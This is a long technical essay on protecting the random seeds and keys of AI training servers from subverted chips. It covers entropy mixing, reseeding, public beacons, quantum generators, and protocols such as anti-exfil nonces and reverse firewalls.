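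Where commitment is impractical, limiting how fast an attacker can try different values also helps. Kelsey describes how NIST's public random beacon computes each result by hashing a whole message, including its digital signature. A separate hardware token makes the signatures and does not release its key. An attacker who took over the beacon's computer would therefore need a new signature from the token for every try and could not move the search to faster machines. If the token made 100 signatures a second, an attacker with one minute would get 6,000 tries, enough to control between 12 and 13 bits of the result.

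### The price of a slow hash

An owner can get a similar effect by making the hash slow. Password systems do this by repeating a hash many times or by using one that needs a lot of memory. Each doubling of the time needed to compute the hash takes about one bit of control away from a malicious source, so a hash a million times slower takes away about 20 bits. Bernstein recommends using a slow hash and considers the extra computation negligible if the system makes only one seed.

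Arnold Reinhold, a contributor to the same mailing list as Kelsey, argued that nobody could hide enough computing power in a chip to run such a hash many times without a noticeable delay. He also saw that the hash would make a weakened generator's output harder to guess. If Becker's Trojan has reduced a generator to 2^32 possibilities, trying them all is easy at a billionth of a second each, but takes over a century of processor time at one second each.

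Kelsey was less convinced, because he thought an attacker whose code could read every input had "pretty much won" and could leak keys in easier ways. He saw more value in a slow hash as protection for systems that start with too little entropy. With 60 bits of entropy, an attacker needs about 2^60 steps to find the seed, and repeating the hash 2^20 times raises that to about 2^80.

Even as insurance, a slow hash can take away more security than it adds. In Kelsey's example, a device collects 8 bits of entropy a second and must be ready 10 seconds after it starts. If it collects for the whole time, it has 80 bits. If it stops after five seconds and spends the other five on a slow hash, it has 40 bits plus perhaps 25 bits' worth of extra work for the attacker, or 65 in all. Collecting entropy during the slow hash and adding it afterward would recover the loss, but it would also let a malicious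 source grind against that last, fast step.

This objection is reasonable for a phone or a router but weak for a training server, because the server's owner can easily spend a minute collecting entropy and another minute hashing it before a run that lasts for months.

### Seeding once or reseeding

Every new seed is another chance for a malicious source to grind. A system that makes one seed at the start of a 90-day run gives the source one chance. A system that reseeds every minute gives it

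90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600

chances. At 16 tries each, that comes to about two million tries, or 2^21, so even the saboteur's luckiest seed of the whole run would have only about 21 chosen bits out of 256. Reseeding therefore does little to help someone guess a key. It does much more for someone who wants to smuggle data out. Four bits per seed add up to 64,800 bytes over the run, and a 256-bit secret would need only 64 seeds, a little over an hour's worth, provided that the controlled bits show up somewhere the saboteur can see them.

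Bernstein concluded from this that a system should collect enough entropy to make one 256-bit secret, then derive every random number from it with a deterministic algorithm and never add entropy again. The Linux manual warned that a generator without new entropy was theoretically vulnerable to attack. Bernstein called this ludicrous, because the people who worry about it still use a single key to encrypt many messages, which relies on the same kind of cryptography.

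The best argument for reseeding is that it lets a system recover after someone steals the generator's state. If the theft happens on day 10 of the run and the system never reseeds, the thief can compute every random number for the remaining 80 days. Bernstein replied that a thief who saw the state used to generate a system's long-term keys already has those keys, so fresh numbers afterward would protect little.

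Brown answered that a device may change hands, for example at the factory, in a shop or during a repair, and the new owner will want numbers that the previous holder cannot predict. Brown also noted that Bernstein's malicious source knows x and y, which amounts to knowing the generator's state, so it is odd to worry about that source while dismissing stolen states as unrealistic.

Both of Brown's points seem sound, but neither requires a new seed every minute. When a rented server passes to a new customer, a fresh seed protects the new customer from the previous one. A copied virtual machine also needs a new seed, and Linux relies on a signal from the host to detect the copying. According to a change recorded in the Linux kernel's *linux-rng/drivers, branch master*, this signal is questionable in a confidential virtual machine, because a malicious host could choose not to send it. Periodic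 reseeding also protects against a missing signal, if the entropy comes from a source the host doesn't control.

Reseeding also has to deliver enough entropy at once. If an attacker knows the generator's state and each reseed adds only 10 unpredictable bits, the attacker can try all 1,024 possibilities, compare them with some visible output, and learn the new state. After 26 reseeds, the system has added 260 bits, but the attacker has needed fewer than 27,000 tries. Searching would have been infeasible if those bits had arrived together. Donenfeld calls this the "premature next" problem. To avoid it, Linux in 2022 waited for 256 bits of estimated entropy before each reseed, but he pointed out that one malicious source could supply nearly all of that total. The newer version of random.c counts entropy only until the generator is first ready, then reseeds on a timer. This avoids the problem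 if RDSEED is unpredictable, because every reseed then adds 256 good bits. If RDSEED is predictable, recovery depends on how much entropy the other sources collect in a minute.

Reseeding helps even less if the saboteur has backdoored the generator's algorithm. Degabriele and colleagues studied generators that satisfy robustness, the strictest usual definition of security, which requires a generator to recover from a stolen state once it has received enough fresh entropy. They showed that a robust generator can contain a backdoor that lets the saboteur use a single output to recover everything generated between one reseed and the next. They then built a generator that stores encrypted snapshots of its last k states and includes them among its ordinary outputs, so the holder of the key can sometimes recover numbers from as many as k reseeds earlier.

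The snapshots take up space, and Degabriele and colleagues proved that a generator with a small state cannot reveal many past states in full. Their bound does not rule out partial leaks or cover future outputs. This is more a reason to choose a generator with a small state and a public design than to avoid reseeding. A backdoored generator that never received new entropy would be worse, because one output could expose the entire run.

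The choice is easier for an AI training run because PyTorch takes its seed from the operating system only once, so the kernel's later reseeds don't affect the random numbers used in training. Training is therefore already close to Bernstein's recommendation, as long as the owner records the seed and reuses it when restarting the run after a crash. The reseeds do affect the keys and nonces that the server makes for its network connections.

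For those, the owner could use the suspect chip only for the first seed and take later entropy from sources that cannot see the pool. Bernstein exempted inputs that an attacker cannot control, such as the owner's typing. With this arrangement, the system can still recover from a theft without giving the chip 129,600 chances. Standard Linux would need changes because it mixes in RDSEED at every reseed.

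### What no combiner can guarantee

Theorists have shown that even a better combiner usually can't remove the remaining influence altogether if the adversary has unlimited computing power. They study a sequence of sources in which the honest ones are independent and each dishonest one may choose its value after seeing all the earlier values.

Suppose three sources each give one bit, and one has been subverted to make the result 1. If the bits are combined with XOR and the subverted source goes last, it can see the other two bits and always force a 1. With a majority vote, it always gives 1, and the result is 0 only if both honest sources give 0. This reduces its influence, but the result is still 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a fair coin.

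Adding honest sources does not solve the problem. Earlier work cited in *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2024) proved that no function can guarantee nearly uniform output in general, even when 99% of the sources are honest. The 2024 paper shows that if each source supplies one bit and 3% of the sources are dishonest, no function can guarantee an output bit within one percentage point of fair. Some functions achieve this precision when dishonest sources are rarer, but the share they can tolerate shrinks as the number of sources grows.

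What remains possible is a weaker guarantee, that the output has high min-entropy. A function that raises the amount of min-entropy per bit is called a condenser. Chattopadhyay, Gurumukhani and Ringach (2023), in *On the Existence of Seedless Condensers*, found a sharp threshold at one half. If more than half of the sources are honest and uniform, some function gives an output with nearly full min-entropy. With g honest sources out of ℓ, where g is half of ℓ or less, no function can guarantee a min-entropy of more than about

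1 / ⌊ℓ/g⌋

of the output's length, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. One honest source out of two gives at most a half, and so do two out of five. One out of three gives a third.

The threshold can be explained by splitting the sequence into an earlier and a later half. If more than half of the sources are honest, each half contains at least one honest source. The honest source in the later half can then act as a seed for extracting randomness from the earlier half, because no source in the earlier half could have seen its output. If exactly half are honest, they may all come first, and the dishonest sources that follow can choose their outputs based on all the honest ones.

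For two sources, concatenating the values reaches the limit. Two 256-bit values, one of them honest, make a 512-bit string with at least 256 bits of min-entropy, and by the theorem no other function can guarantee a noticeably higher proportion of min-entropy.

These results also show how much reading order matters. If two of three sources are honest and the dishonest one sees only the values read before its own, the output can have nearly full min-entropy. If the dishonest source can see both honest values regardless of its position in the sequence, the guarantee falls to two-thirds of full min-entropy.

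The 2024 paper describes explicit condensers that work when 51% of the sources are honest, but they are more theoretical than practical for a server. The simplest produces an output about a ten-thousandth as long as its combined inputs. An ordinary hash is a better choice for a server's owner, because a real chip has time to try only a limited number of inputs. A chip that tried 2^40 inputs would still leave about 216 of a hash's 256 bits outside its control.

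The theory explains why keys and coin tosses need different treatment. If an m-bit result has m − Δ bits of min-entropy, no outcome can be more than 2^Δ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. Grinding obeys the same limit, with 16 tries corresponding to Δ = 4. Making a one-in-2^256 guess 16 times likelier to succeed is harmless, but the limit offers no protection for an event that would happen half the time anyway, such as a coin landing heads. An owner who needs a fair choice between a few options, such as which of ten training runs to audit, should therefore use commitment.

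### When the suspect chip does the mixing

Reading order and a slow hash do not help at level 3, because the chip can skip the hash and return a seed its maker chose.

The owner can record the inputs and repeat the hash on a machine from another vendor. A seed that the chip had substituted would not match. But this check cannot detect grinding, because an input that the chip selected from a million candidates still hashes to the correct value. The owner therefore also needs commitment, which fixes the inputs before anyone can adapt to them.

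The alternative is to mix on a small separate computer. The suspect server sends its own number first, the separate computer adds the others, and the server receives only the finished seed. This prevents the server from influencing the seed, but the server could still ignore it afterward.

Recording the inputs is safe for a training seed, which can be public once the sources have committed to their values. For a key, the recorded inputs are as sensitive as the key, so the second machine must be one the owner would trust with the key.

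## Choosing sources that do not fail together

A mixture protects a seed as long as it includes at least one source the saboteur cannot predict. Adding sources makes this more likely, but it helps much less if a single event could spoil several of them.

Suppose an owner mixes three sources and puts the chance that somebody has subverted any one of them at 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are bad is

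0.05³ = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose all three contain a noise chip from the same supplier, and there is a 4% chance that someone has corrupted that supplier and so spoiled every chip it sells. Each source still has a 5% chance of being bad, because its separate risk is now only about 1.04%. But the chance that all three are bad becomes

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104³ ≈ 0.04

or 1 in 25, which is 320 times as high. A fourth and fifth source from the same supplier would leave it at 1 in 25. Replacing one of the three with an equally risky source from an unrelated supplier would cut it to about 1 in 500. Even a poor unrelated source, with a 20% chance of being subverted, would bring it down to 1 in 125 if the owner added it as a fourth.

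These percentages are invented, and nobody has good data for real ones. But even a small shared risk is enough to account for most of the chance of losing all three sources. If the supplier's share of the 5% were only half a percentage point, that chance would be about 1 in 200.

### What the sources must not share

Bennett and Smolin wanted their beacons to be "spatially and administratively separated". Separate operators are not enough, because two honest operators who bought noise hardware from the same dishonest supplier would both broadcast numbers that the supplier could predict.

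Chips with different brand names can also fail together. Two rival companies may send their designs to the same factory, which could insert a dopant Trojan like Becker's. They may also license the same noise circuit or answer to the same government. An owner should therefore ask who designed each source, who manufactured it and who writes its firmware.

Combining sources that rely on different physical processes helps mainly against accidents and outside interference. Two identical circuits on one board may both fail when the board overheats or its supply voltage drops. A source that relies on a different process and has its own power supply is less likely to fail at the same time.

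No source should be able to read another's output, so sources should not share memory or a bus (the wires over which devices in a computer exchange data). A network link can also expose a source's output. If the suspect server collects bits from a second machine over an encrypted connection, it uses its own random numbers to help make the connection's key. An adversary who could predict those numbers might decrypt the traffic and read the second machine's bits. The owner can avoid this by using a private cable or a key installed by hand beforehand.

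Finally, the mixing should happen on a machine that no suspected party made or runs. That machine can override every source, so its own noise circuit adds no protection against its maker.

Statistical tests cannot establish that two entropy sources are independent. *Information-Theoretic Solutions for Seedless QRNG Bootstrapping and Hybrid PQC-QKD Key Combination* (Vieira Giestinhas and Spiller, 2026) proposes using one quantum generator's raw output as the seed for extracting randomness from another's. Its proof requires the two outputs to be uncorrelated even to an adversary with unlimited computing power. If the same saboteur had made both generators output encrypted counters, the outputs would look uncorrelated to the owner, but the saboteur could predict both. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from how the devices were built and connected.

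### Sources an owner can run

**A second vendor's CPU** is the easiest addition for a company that already owns both Intel and AMD servers. It is fast, and the two vendors' CPUs often have different faults. EntrySign and the false zeros from RDSEED were both AMD problems, so neither would have affected the numbers from an Intel machine. The second CPU must be in a separate computer with its own memory. But its design is as closed as the first one's, and both companies are American, so this pairing offers little reassurance to a buyer mainly worried about the US government.

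Linux already collects **timing jitter**, the small variation in when events such as interrupts occur, so using it requires no extra hardware. At access level 1 it counts as a second source, because a rigged noise circuit cannot affect when a disk or network card interrupts the processor. But the CPU measures these times with its own clock. If the whole CPU is subverted, its maker can make it report any times, so jitter and RDSEED from the same chip count as one source. Even if the CPU is not subverted, someone watching the network can estimate when packets arrived.

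**A separate noise device with an open design** allows a design review that a closed CPU does not, and tests of the raw noise if the device exposes it. A simple circuit made from common parts is also hard to sabotage in advance, because the makers of those parts don't know what customers will build with them. But a published design doesn't prove that the delivered device matches it. Owners should open a few finished devices and compare them with the design, or have someone other than the seller assemble them. Low speed hardly matters, because a device that produced only 1,000 bits of min-entropy a second would supply 256 bits in about a quarter of a second.

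**Dice** do not depend on the chip industry. A fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits per roll, so 256 bits take 100 rolls. If the die is loaded so that its most likely face comes up a quarter of the time, each roll still has two bits of min-entropy, and 128 rolls are enough, which takes less than 11 minutes at five seconds a roll.

People can cheat at dice, and NIST notes that an expert in sleight of hand could rig a coin flip. To guard against this, several people from different departments can each roll their own dice, so that one honest participant is enough to keep the mixed result unpredictable. They also have to keep cameras away and type the results into the mixing machine, not directly into a suspect server that could read them. This procedure is practical for a master key or the single seed of a long training run, but not for a server that needs new entropy every minute.

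### Why a public beacon cannot supply a secret

NIST's public beacon posts 512 bits every 60 seconds. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each value combines the output of at least two separate generators and is published with a number, a time and a signature. Each also includes a hash of the previous one, so even NIST could not change an old value without detection.

NIST warns users not to use beacon values as secret keys. Mixing a beacon value with a suspect chip's output doesn't solve the problem, because the chip's maker can look up the beacon value and repeat the calculation. For the same reason, adding a beacon value doesn't make the noise that protects people's privacy any harder for the maker to predict.

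A randomness beacon does help when the danger is that somebody will choose the result. Suppose a company announces on Monday that a hash of the beacon's value at noon on Tuesday will determine the order of its training data. If the beacon is honest, neither an employee nor a chip can steer that order, because the rule is fixed before anyone knows the value. The same method works for selecting training data, splitting it into training and test sets, setting initial weights, applying dropout and choosing which parts of a run to audit. One of NIST's stated aims for its beacon is to stop auditors from biasing a selection and to stop those they audit from knowing it in advance.

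The announcement has to name one particular value. The drand network, a beacon run jointly by several organisations, offers a service called quicknet that publishes a value every three seconds, or 28,800 a day, according to drand (2023). An employee who could wait up to a day for a convenient value would have almost 15 bits of influence over the seed.

### How drand divides control

NIST operates its beacon alone, so users have to trust that nobody there knows the values early. In drand, the participants share a private key x that none of them holds. Each value comes from a signature

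σ = x · H(m)

where m is the message for that round and H turns it into a point on an elliptic curve. As Cloudflare, one of the organisations that helped set up the network, explains in its documentation, a given key and message have only one valid signature. The signers therefore have no room for grinding.

Suppose a key is shared so that any two of three participants can sign. The key x is the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each participant receives a different point elsewhere on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line. The participants combine partial signatures in the same way, which gives them the signature σ without revealing x. Larger groups use a curve that takes more points to determine, and drand requires more than half of the participants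 to sign.

drand's *Security Model* sets out what happens if participants turn dishonest. Below the required number, they learn nothing about future values. If enough of them collude, they can calculate every future value but still cannot change any. A completely corrupted drand is therefore predictable, like a chip at access level 1, but it cannot adapt its value to cancel another source's.

An attacker could also knock about half of the participants offline and become the last contributor needed, which would let them see a value first and delay its release. If too many participants are offline, the beacon stops. A company planning to use drand should decide in advance to wait in that case, because switching at the last minute would let someone choose which source to use. drand's signatures are not designed to resist quantum computers, although Cloudflare lists this as a future aim.

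### What a quantum label is worth

Quantum generators appeal to buyers because, in the usual interpretation of quantum theory, no one could predict the results of some measurements, even in principle. For example, a generator might send single photons at a half-silvered mirror and record whether each one passes through or reflects.

However, buyers must trust an ordinary quantum product as much as any other chip. They cannot see how it produces its bits, and an encrypted counter would pass the same tests. Even a genuine device mixes quantum randomness with noise from its electronics. Pivoluska and Plesch (2015), in *Device Independent Random Number Generation*, describe attacks that bias such devices by changing their temperature or supply voltage.

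In March 2026 the European standards body ETSI published guidance on these weaknesses, *Implementation Guidelines for Quantum Random Number Generators*. It warns that sensors, power supplies and signal processors can add predictable patterns to the output, according to *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mark Pecen, who chairs ETSI's quantum committee, told Pogorelec's publication that "secure randomness rests on the integrity of the entire implementation". The guidance recommends verifying the quantum source, monitoring it while it runs and protecting the connection to the application. These precautions are sensible, but a buyer needs the maker's cooperation to verify the source inside a closed product.

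*Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a hardware quantum source stopped an attack that tampers with text sampling, but the adversary in that study controlled only the software generator.

### Testing the physics instead of trusting the maker

Device-independent certification gives a much stronger guarantee because it uses a Bell test, which can show that results were unpredictable without relying on a description of the equipment.

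The simplest version is a game for two boxes that cannot communicate. Each receives a random question, 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. Their answers should differ if both questions are 1 and match otherwise. Suppose the maker stored the answers in advance. To win whenever the first box gets question 0, the second box must give the same answer to both questions, since each must match the first box's answer. But when the first box gets question 1, its answer must match one of those identical answers and differ from the other, which is impossible. Stored answers therefore win for at most three of the four combinations of questions, or 75% of rounds.

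Boxes that measure entangled photons, whose properties are linked even at a distance, can score about 85%. A score reliably above 75% therefore shows that nobody could have known all the answers beforehand, and the margin above 75% gives a lower limit on the answers' min-entropy.

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes CURBy, a public beacon built on a test of this type. CURBy's two measuring stations are about 110 metres apart, which light covers in about 0.37 millionths of a second. Each station has to record its result before a signal travelling at the speed of light could reveal the other's question. The experiment runs 15 million rounds in about a minute, certifies at least 820 bits of min-entropy and extracts 512 bits from them. In its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, an average of 186 values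 a day. It can measure for only about 17 hours a day, because the cooling for its superconducting detectors has to stop regularly.

Kavuri and colleagues still assume that the stations' clocks and measured distances are accurate, that the recording equipment is trustworthy and secure, and that the questions are independent of the measuring devices. The questions come from ordinary hardware generators, which supply two bits per round, so each 512-bit value uses about 30 million bits of conventional randomness. If the boxes' maker could predict the questions, the boxes could win every round with stored answers. Pivoluska and Plesch explain that every such protocol needs some randomness to start with.

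CURBy also divides the work. NIST takes the measurements, the University of Colorado analyses them, and drand supplies the seed for the extractor. The university fixes its analysis before the measurements begin, and the participants commit to the measured data before drand releases the seed. They record each step in linked chains of hashes, so outsiders can check the order of events.

Outsiders still cannot see the photons, and NIST describes Bell tests as giving assurance to the people who run the experiment. A dishonest laboratory could invent its data. But as long as drand was honest, the laboratory could not choose data to get the result it wanted, because it would have to commit to its data before seeing the seed.

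This division makes CURBy hard to corrupt, but it also means that NIST's beacon, drand and CURBy are not three independent sources. NIST runs its own beacon and makes the measurements for CURBy, which also depends on drand. A company that combined all three would rely mostly on two organisations.

### A chip that checks its own detector

In June 2026 the National University of Singapore announced a chip that applies part of this approach in a small device. According to NUS CDE (2026), the university's engineering college, the chip checks its own measuring hardware as it runs. Zhang, Primaatmaja and colleagues (2024) first published the underlying research as a preprint, *Self-testing quantum randomness expansion on an integrated photonic chip*.

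The chip prepares weak pulses of laser light in four known states and sends them to a detector that the user does not have to trust. In randomly chosen test rounds, a scoring rule compares the detector's responses with those of an ideal one. If the scores fall outside the allowed range, the protocol discards the run. Otherwise, an extractor turns the results into nearly uniform bits. The security proof holds even against an adversary whose quantum system was entangled with the detector before the run.

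The user must still trust the part that prepares the light, keep the chip in a secure place, and supply private random numbers to choose the test rounds and inputs, so the chip expands randomness that the owner already has. The design helps against a detector that wears out or that somebody has tampered with. It is much less useful to a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer, because the trusted light circuits and the untrusted detector are on the same chip.

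NUS CDE gives the chip's rate as 64 bits per second, compared with more than 100 gigabits per second for some quantum generators that require trust in the whole device. The preprint's figures imply a higher rate for the chip, about 5,110 bits per second (0.000511 new bits per round at 10 million rounds a second). Either rate is enough for a training seed, since even the lower one would supply 256 bits in four seconds. But each of the preprint's runs produced 15.33 million bits, which implies about 30 billion rounds, or 50 minutes at full speed, before the check was complete.

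The detector's efficiency is 69.1%, only slightly above the 67% that the protocol needs. The team has made photodiodes that reach 92.4% and projects a rate of 68 megabits per second with them, but has shown that rate so far only in simulations.

### Putting a set together

| Source | Rate | Can it supply a secret? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor's CPU | Up to 800 megabytes per second for Intel's RDRAND | Yes | A factory, government or design shared with the first CPU |
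| Timing jitter | Depends on the machine's activity | Yes, at access level 1 | The suspect CPU, which measures it |
| Open noise device | Depends on the device | Yes | A unit that doesn't match its design |
| Dice | About 2.58 bits per roll | Yes | Onlookers, or the machine that receives the results |
| Ordinary quantum generator | Over 100 gigabits per second for the fastest | Yes | A dishonest maker, or faulty electronics |
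| Self-checking quantum chip | 64 bits per second | Yes | A dishonest maker, or predictable inputs |
| NIST beacon | 512 bits per minute | No | NIST, or an intruder there |
| drand quicknet | One value every three seconds | No | Collusion by more than half of the participants |
| CURBy | 512 bits, about 186 times a day | No | NIST's laboratory and drand failing together |

For keys and privacy noise, it is reasonable to combine an open noise device with a second vendor's CPU and to use dice for the first seed. A quantum generator is worth adding if its maker is independent of the other makers, but the owner should give it no more credit than any other closed device.

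For seeds that can be public, the company can get most of the protection it needs by naming in advance which future beacon value it will use. In case the beacon's operators know their values early, the company can also mix in its own number, as long as it commits to that number before the beacon publishes. A saboteur would then need to corrupt the beacon and also learn or influence the company's number in time. The beacons are free to use, so the main requirement is the discipline to announce the rule beforehand and keep to it.

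## Making a chip prove that it used outside randomness

The suspect chip has to generate some secrets itself, however well the owner mixes entropy sources, because those secrets are useful only if nobody else has a copy. They include the identity key that proves a device is genuine, the nonce in each ECDSA signature, and the keys for an encrypted session. The owner can send the chip good entropy, but a subverted chip can discard it, use a key its maker already knows, and return a public key that looks normal.

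Chips that haven't been subverted can fail here too. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs et al., 2018) cites a design bug in Infineon chips that caused critical vulnerabilities in millions of electronic passports, laptops and other devices. Users of those chips were worse off than people who relied on standard software libraries.

Published defences let the owner check from outside that a secret contains the owner's contribution, without learning the secret.

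### Generating a key jointly

True2F protects the USB tokens that people use to confirm a login. The token holds secret keys and signs a challenge from the website, and the browser passes messages between the token and the website. Dauterman and colleagues ran True2F on a token that Google's employees use, which required new firmware but no new hardware.

A secret key in this system is an exponent x, and the matching public key is gˣ, where g is a public number. As with Dual EC, nobody can feasibly work back from the public key to the secret. The browser and the token make the first pair of keys together:

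1. The browser picks a random number v and sends the token a commitment to it, which is a hash of v and a second random number.
2. The token picks its own random number w and sends gʷ.
3. The browser reveals v and computes the public key X = gʷ × gᵛ.
4. The token checks v against the commitment and takes x = v + w as its secret key.

A small example uses g = 5 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. If w is 6, the token sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. If v is 9, the browser computes the remainder of 5⁹, which is 11, and multiplies it by 8 to get 88, which has a remainder of 19. The token adds 6 and 9 to get 15, and 5¹⁵ also has a remainder of 19. With numbers of realistic size, the browser could not work out w from the value the token sends, so it would not learn the secret key.

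The token cannot bias the result, because it has to send gʷ before it receives v. If it used a different key, its signatures would fail the check against X. The browser's commitment to v protects an honest token, because without it the browser could wait for gʷ and then try many values of v to bias the public key.

A maker who can predict w still needs v to calculate the secret key, so an attacker has to compromise both the token and the user's computer. Dauterman and colleagues call this "strongest-link" security. The guarantee holds only if the browser follows the protocol and has good random numbers of its own, and the proof models the hash as a random oracle.

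The token also needs a separate key for each website, and it could leak a bit of a secret through its choice of each new public key. True2F removes that choice by making the token calculate a number y from its master secret for each account and prove to the browser that y is correct. The browser then accepts only Xʸ as the new public key.

Dauterman and colleagues also describe a simpler option, in which the user makes the master key on a separate machine and loads it onto the token. This avoids the token's generator, but the user must trust the other machine, and the token must accept keys from outside.

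### Adding the owner's number to a nonce

A saboteur who controls a few bits of each signature's nonce can eventually calculate the signing key, even if the key itself is sound. Hardware wallets, the small devices that hold people's cryptocurrency keys, are an obvious target because their signatures appear on a public ledger. BitBox's *Anti-klepto explained* describes a malicious wallet that tries many nonces until the public part of the signature shows a pattern only the attacker can recognise. A few dozen signatures can be enough to reveal the seed from which the wallet derives all its keys.

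The defence, which wallet makers call anti-klepto or anti-exfil, resembles joint key generation:

1. The owner's computer picks a random number u and sends the wallet a commitment to it.
2. The wallet calculates a nonce k from its secret key, the message and the commitment, and sends the point R = kG, where G is a public point on the curve.
3. The computer reveals u.
4. The wallet checks u against the commitment, calculates t = H(R, u), where H is a hash, and signs with the nonce k + t.
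5. The computer calculates R + tG and checks that the signature matches this point.

*Nonce blinding protocol for hardware wallets and airgapped signers* (Marko, 2020) gives this formula for the final nonce and reports a working prototype on the BitBox02 wallet. The wallet commits to k by sending R before it receives u, so it cannot control the sum.

The wallet must include the commitment when it calculates k, or a malicious computer could steal the key. Suppose k depended only on the key and the message. The computer could ask for two signatures on the same message with different values of u, and would get

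s₁ × (k + t₁) = h + r₁ × a

s₂ × (k + t₂) = h + r₂ × a

with the same letters as in the earlier ECDSA equation. The computer knows everything except k and a, so it can solve the two equations for both. When k also depends on the commitment, a new u produces a new k, and the second equation adds another unknown.

Poelstra and Nick of Blockstream write in *Anti-Exfil* that the idea had existed for many years before their team produced the first production-ready code. Shift Crypto, which makes the BitBox, helped with the code and was the first to add the feature to a wallet. Blockstream's wallet, Jade, also has it, according to Blockstream's *What is Anti-Exfil and how does it work?* (2026). BitBox's undated page *How almost all hardware wallets can steal your seed* lists the BitBox and Jade as the only two wallets that had implemented it.

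True2F also uses its joint key generation to make nonces. Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one, so a token could send one bit by choosing between them. True2F prevents this by having the browser choose at random. Together, these protections increase the time the token takes to handle a login from 23 to 57 milliseconds.

A device can still signal by refusing to answer. If the user throws a token away after its first failure, as Dauterman and colleagues advise, the token can leak about log₂(T + 1) bits over T logins, because it can fail at any one of them or not at all. That is about 10 bits in 1,000 logins.

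BitBox's software library is less strict. When a signature fails the check, the library returns an error message saying that the device might be trying to leak the seed "if this happens repeatedly". But each retry with a new u gives the wallet another chance to grind, so the owner should set a limit on failures beforehand.

The computer can't be sure of stopping leaks outside the protocol, such as a hidden radio or the time the device takes to answer. Making every answer take a fixed time, such as five seconds, reduces the timing leak.

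The method can also work for several parties that distrust one another. In *Nonce blinding protocol for hardware wallets and airgapped signers*, a developer describes a wallet whose main processor does not trust its closed security chip, while the owner's computer trusts neither. The processor and the computer each commit to a number, the security chip adds both to its nonce, and each contributor checks that its own number was included. The computer doesn't need to know that the processor contributed.

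### Signatures that leave no choice

Another approach is to remove the random choice, as EdDSA does by calculating its nonces. However, a signature made with any other nonce is also valid, and only someone with the secret key can repeat the calculation to check whether the chip used the right one.

Asking the chip to sign the same message twice is a weak check. Different signatures would expose a chip that picked its nonces at random, but a saboteur could make the signatures match by having the chip calculate each nonce from the message and a number the saboteur knows.

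Dauterman and colleagues considered loading a seed onto the token and keeping a copy in the browser, so the browser could predict everything an honest token would do. They rejected this because anyone who broke into the browser could steal the copy and calculate all the token's secrets, leaving little point in having a token.

Some signature schemes avoid the dilemma because each message has only one valid signature under a given key. BLS and a form of RSA called Full Domain Hash have this property. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the chip cannot hide information in it. True2F needed its more complicated protocol because the login standard requires ECDSA. For a new system, a unique signature scheme with a jointly generated key is simpler.

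### Changing the messages on their way out

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) developed a general theory of such defences. They proposed a cryptographic reverse firewall, a separate machine between a user's computer and the outside world. It may modify the messages that pass through it to stop a corrupted computer from sending secrets to attackers. They proved that any protocol can be converted into one with a firewall that prevents such leaks.

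Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a public connection, shows how a firewall can do this without learning the secret. One party picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, the other picks b and sends gᵇ, and both can then calculate gᵃᵇ. With the small numbers used earlier, if a is 4 and b is 9, the parties send 4 and 11 and agree on 13. A saboteur who can predict a and sees the 11 can raise 11 to the fourth power and also get 13.

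Now suppose a firewall generates its own secret number, 3, and raises each passing message to that power. The chip's 4 becomes 18 on the way out, and the other party's 11 becomes 20 on the way in. Both parties calculate 12, but the saboteur still calculates 13. With numbers of realistic size, the firewall cannot calculate the shared secret either, because it has neither a nor b.

This simple version would not work if the chip signed its messages, because changing them would invalidate the signatures. The firewall also needs good randomness of its own, and all the chip's messages have to pass through it. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen point out in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* that another common assumption is that the corrupted device still does its normal job. A device that breaks the protocol on purpose can send a signal by failing, as a True2F token can.

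### Testing a generator in parts

In *Cliptography* (2015), Alexander Russell, Qiang Tang, Moti Yung and Hong-Sheng Zhou tried to reduce how much of the device the owner must trust. They started from the problem that tests of a complete generator's output can miss a kleptographic backdoor.

In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary* (2017), Russell and colleagues split the generator into three parts, two that produce random values and one that hashes those values together. A tester examines each part separately. A small piece of trusted code then runs the parts in isolation from one another and passes the values between them.

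A single part that generates random values could try many of them until it found one whose hash favored an attacker. Using two isolated parts prevents this, because neither has access to the other's value. The tests only have to show that the values are hard to guess, which is much easier than ruling out every hidden pattern.

Even that is difficult if a part can store information between runs. Repeated values would expose a part with no memory and few possible outputs, but a part that outputs an encrypted counter avoids repeats by storing the current count. The method therefore depends on isolating the parts and preventing them from storing information between runs, as well as on the trusted code and the hash.

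In the 2017 tutorial *Cliptography*, Tang and Yung write that these strategies can protect most basic cryptographic tools, including signatures and public-key encryption, if engineers implement the tools accordingly. That condition is a serious obstacle for someone buying a finished accelerator, because they can't run parts of its generator separately, and the code that joins the parts would normally be the vendor's own firmware.

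### Keys made inside NVIDIA's accelerators

NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that encrypts data travelling between the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) used patents, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepted messages to piece together how the mode works on the H100.

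The chip's most basic secret is its identity key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses at the factory. NVIDIA states in its H100 white paper that it destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. A buyer cannot verify this, and because the key is permanent, the buyer cannot add randomness to it later.

The GPU derives an attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses the key to sign reports on its own state. The derivation is deterministic, so the owner cannot add entropy, and the GPU would derive the same key after every reset unless its firmware changed. A reset alone would therefore not replace a leaked key.

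When the owner's software requests a report, it sends the GPU a random value of at least 128 bits and later checks that the report contains it. This proves that the report is new and not a replay of an old one. NVIDIA calls the value a nonce, but it is different from the secret nonce used to sign the report with ECDSA. The check does not show that the owner's value influenced that secret nonce.

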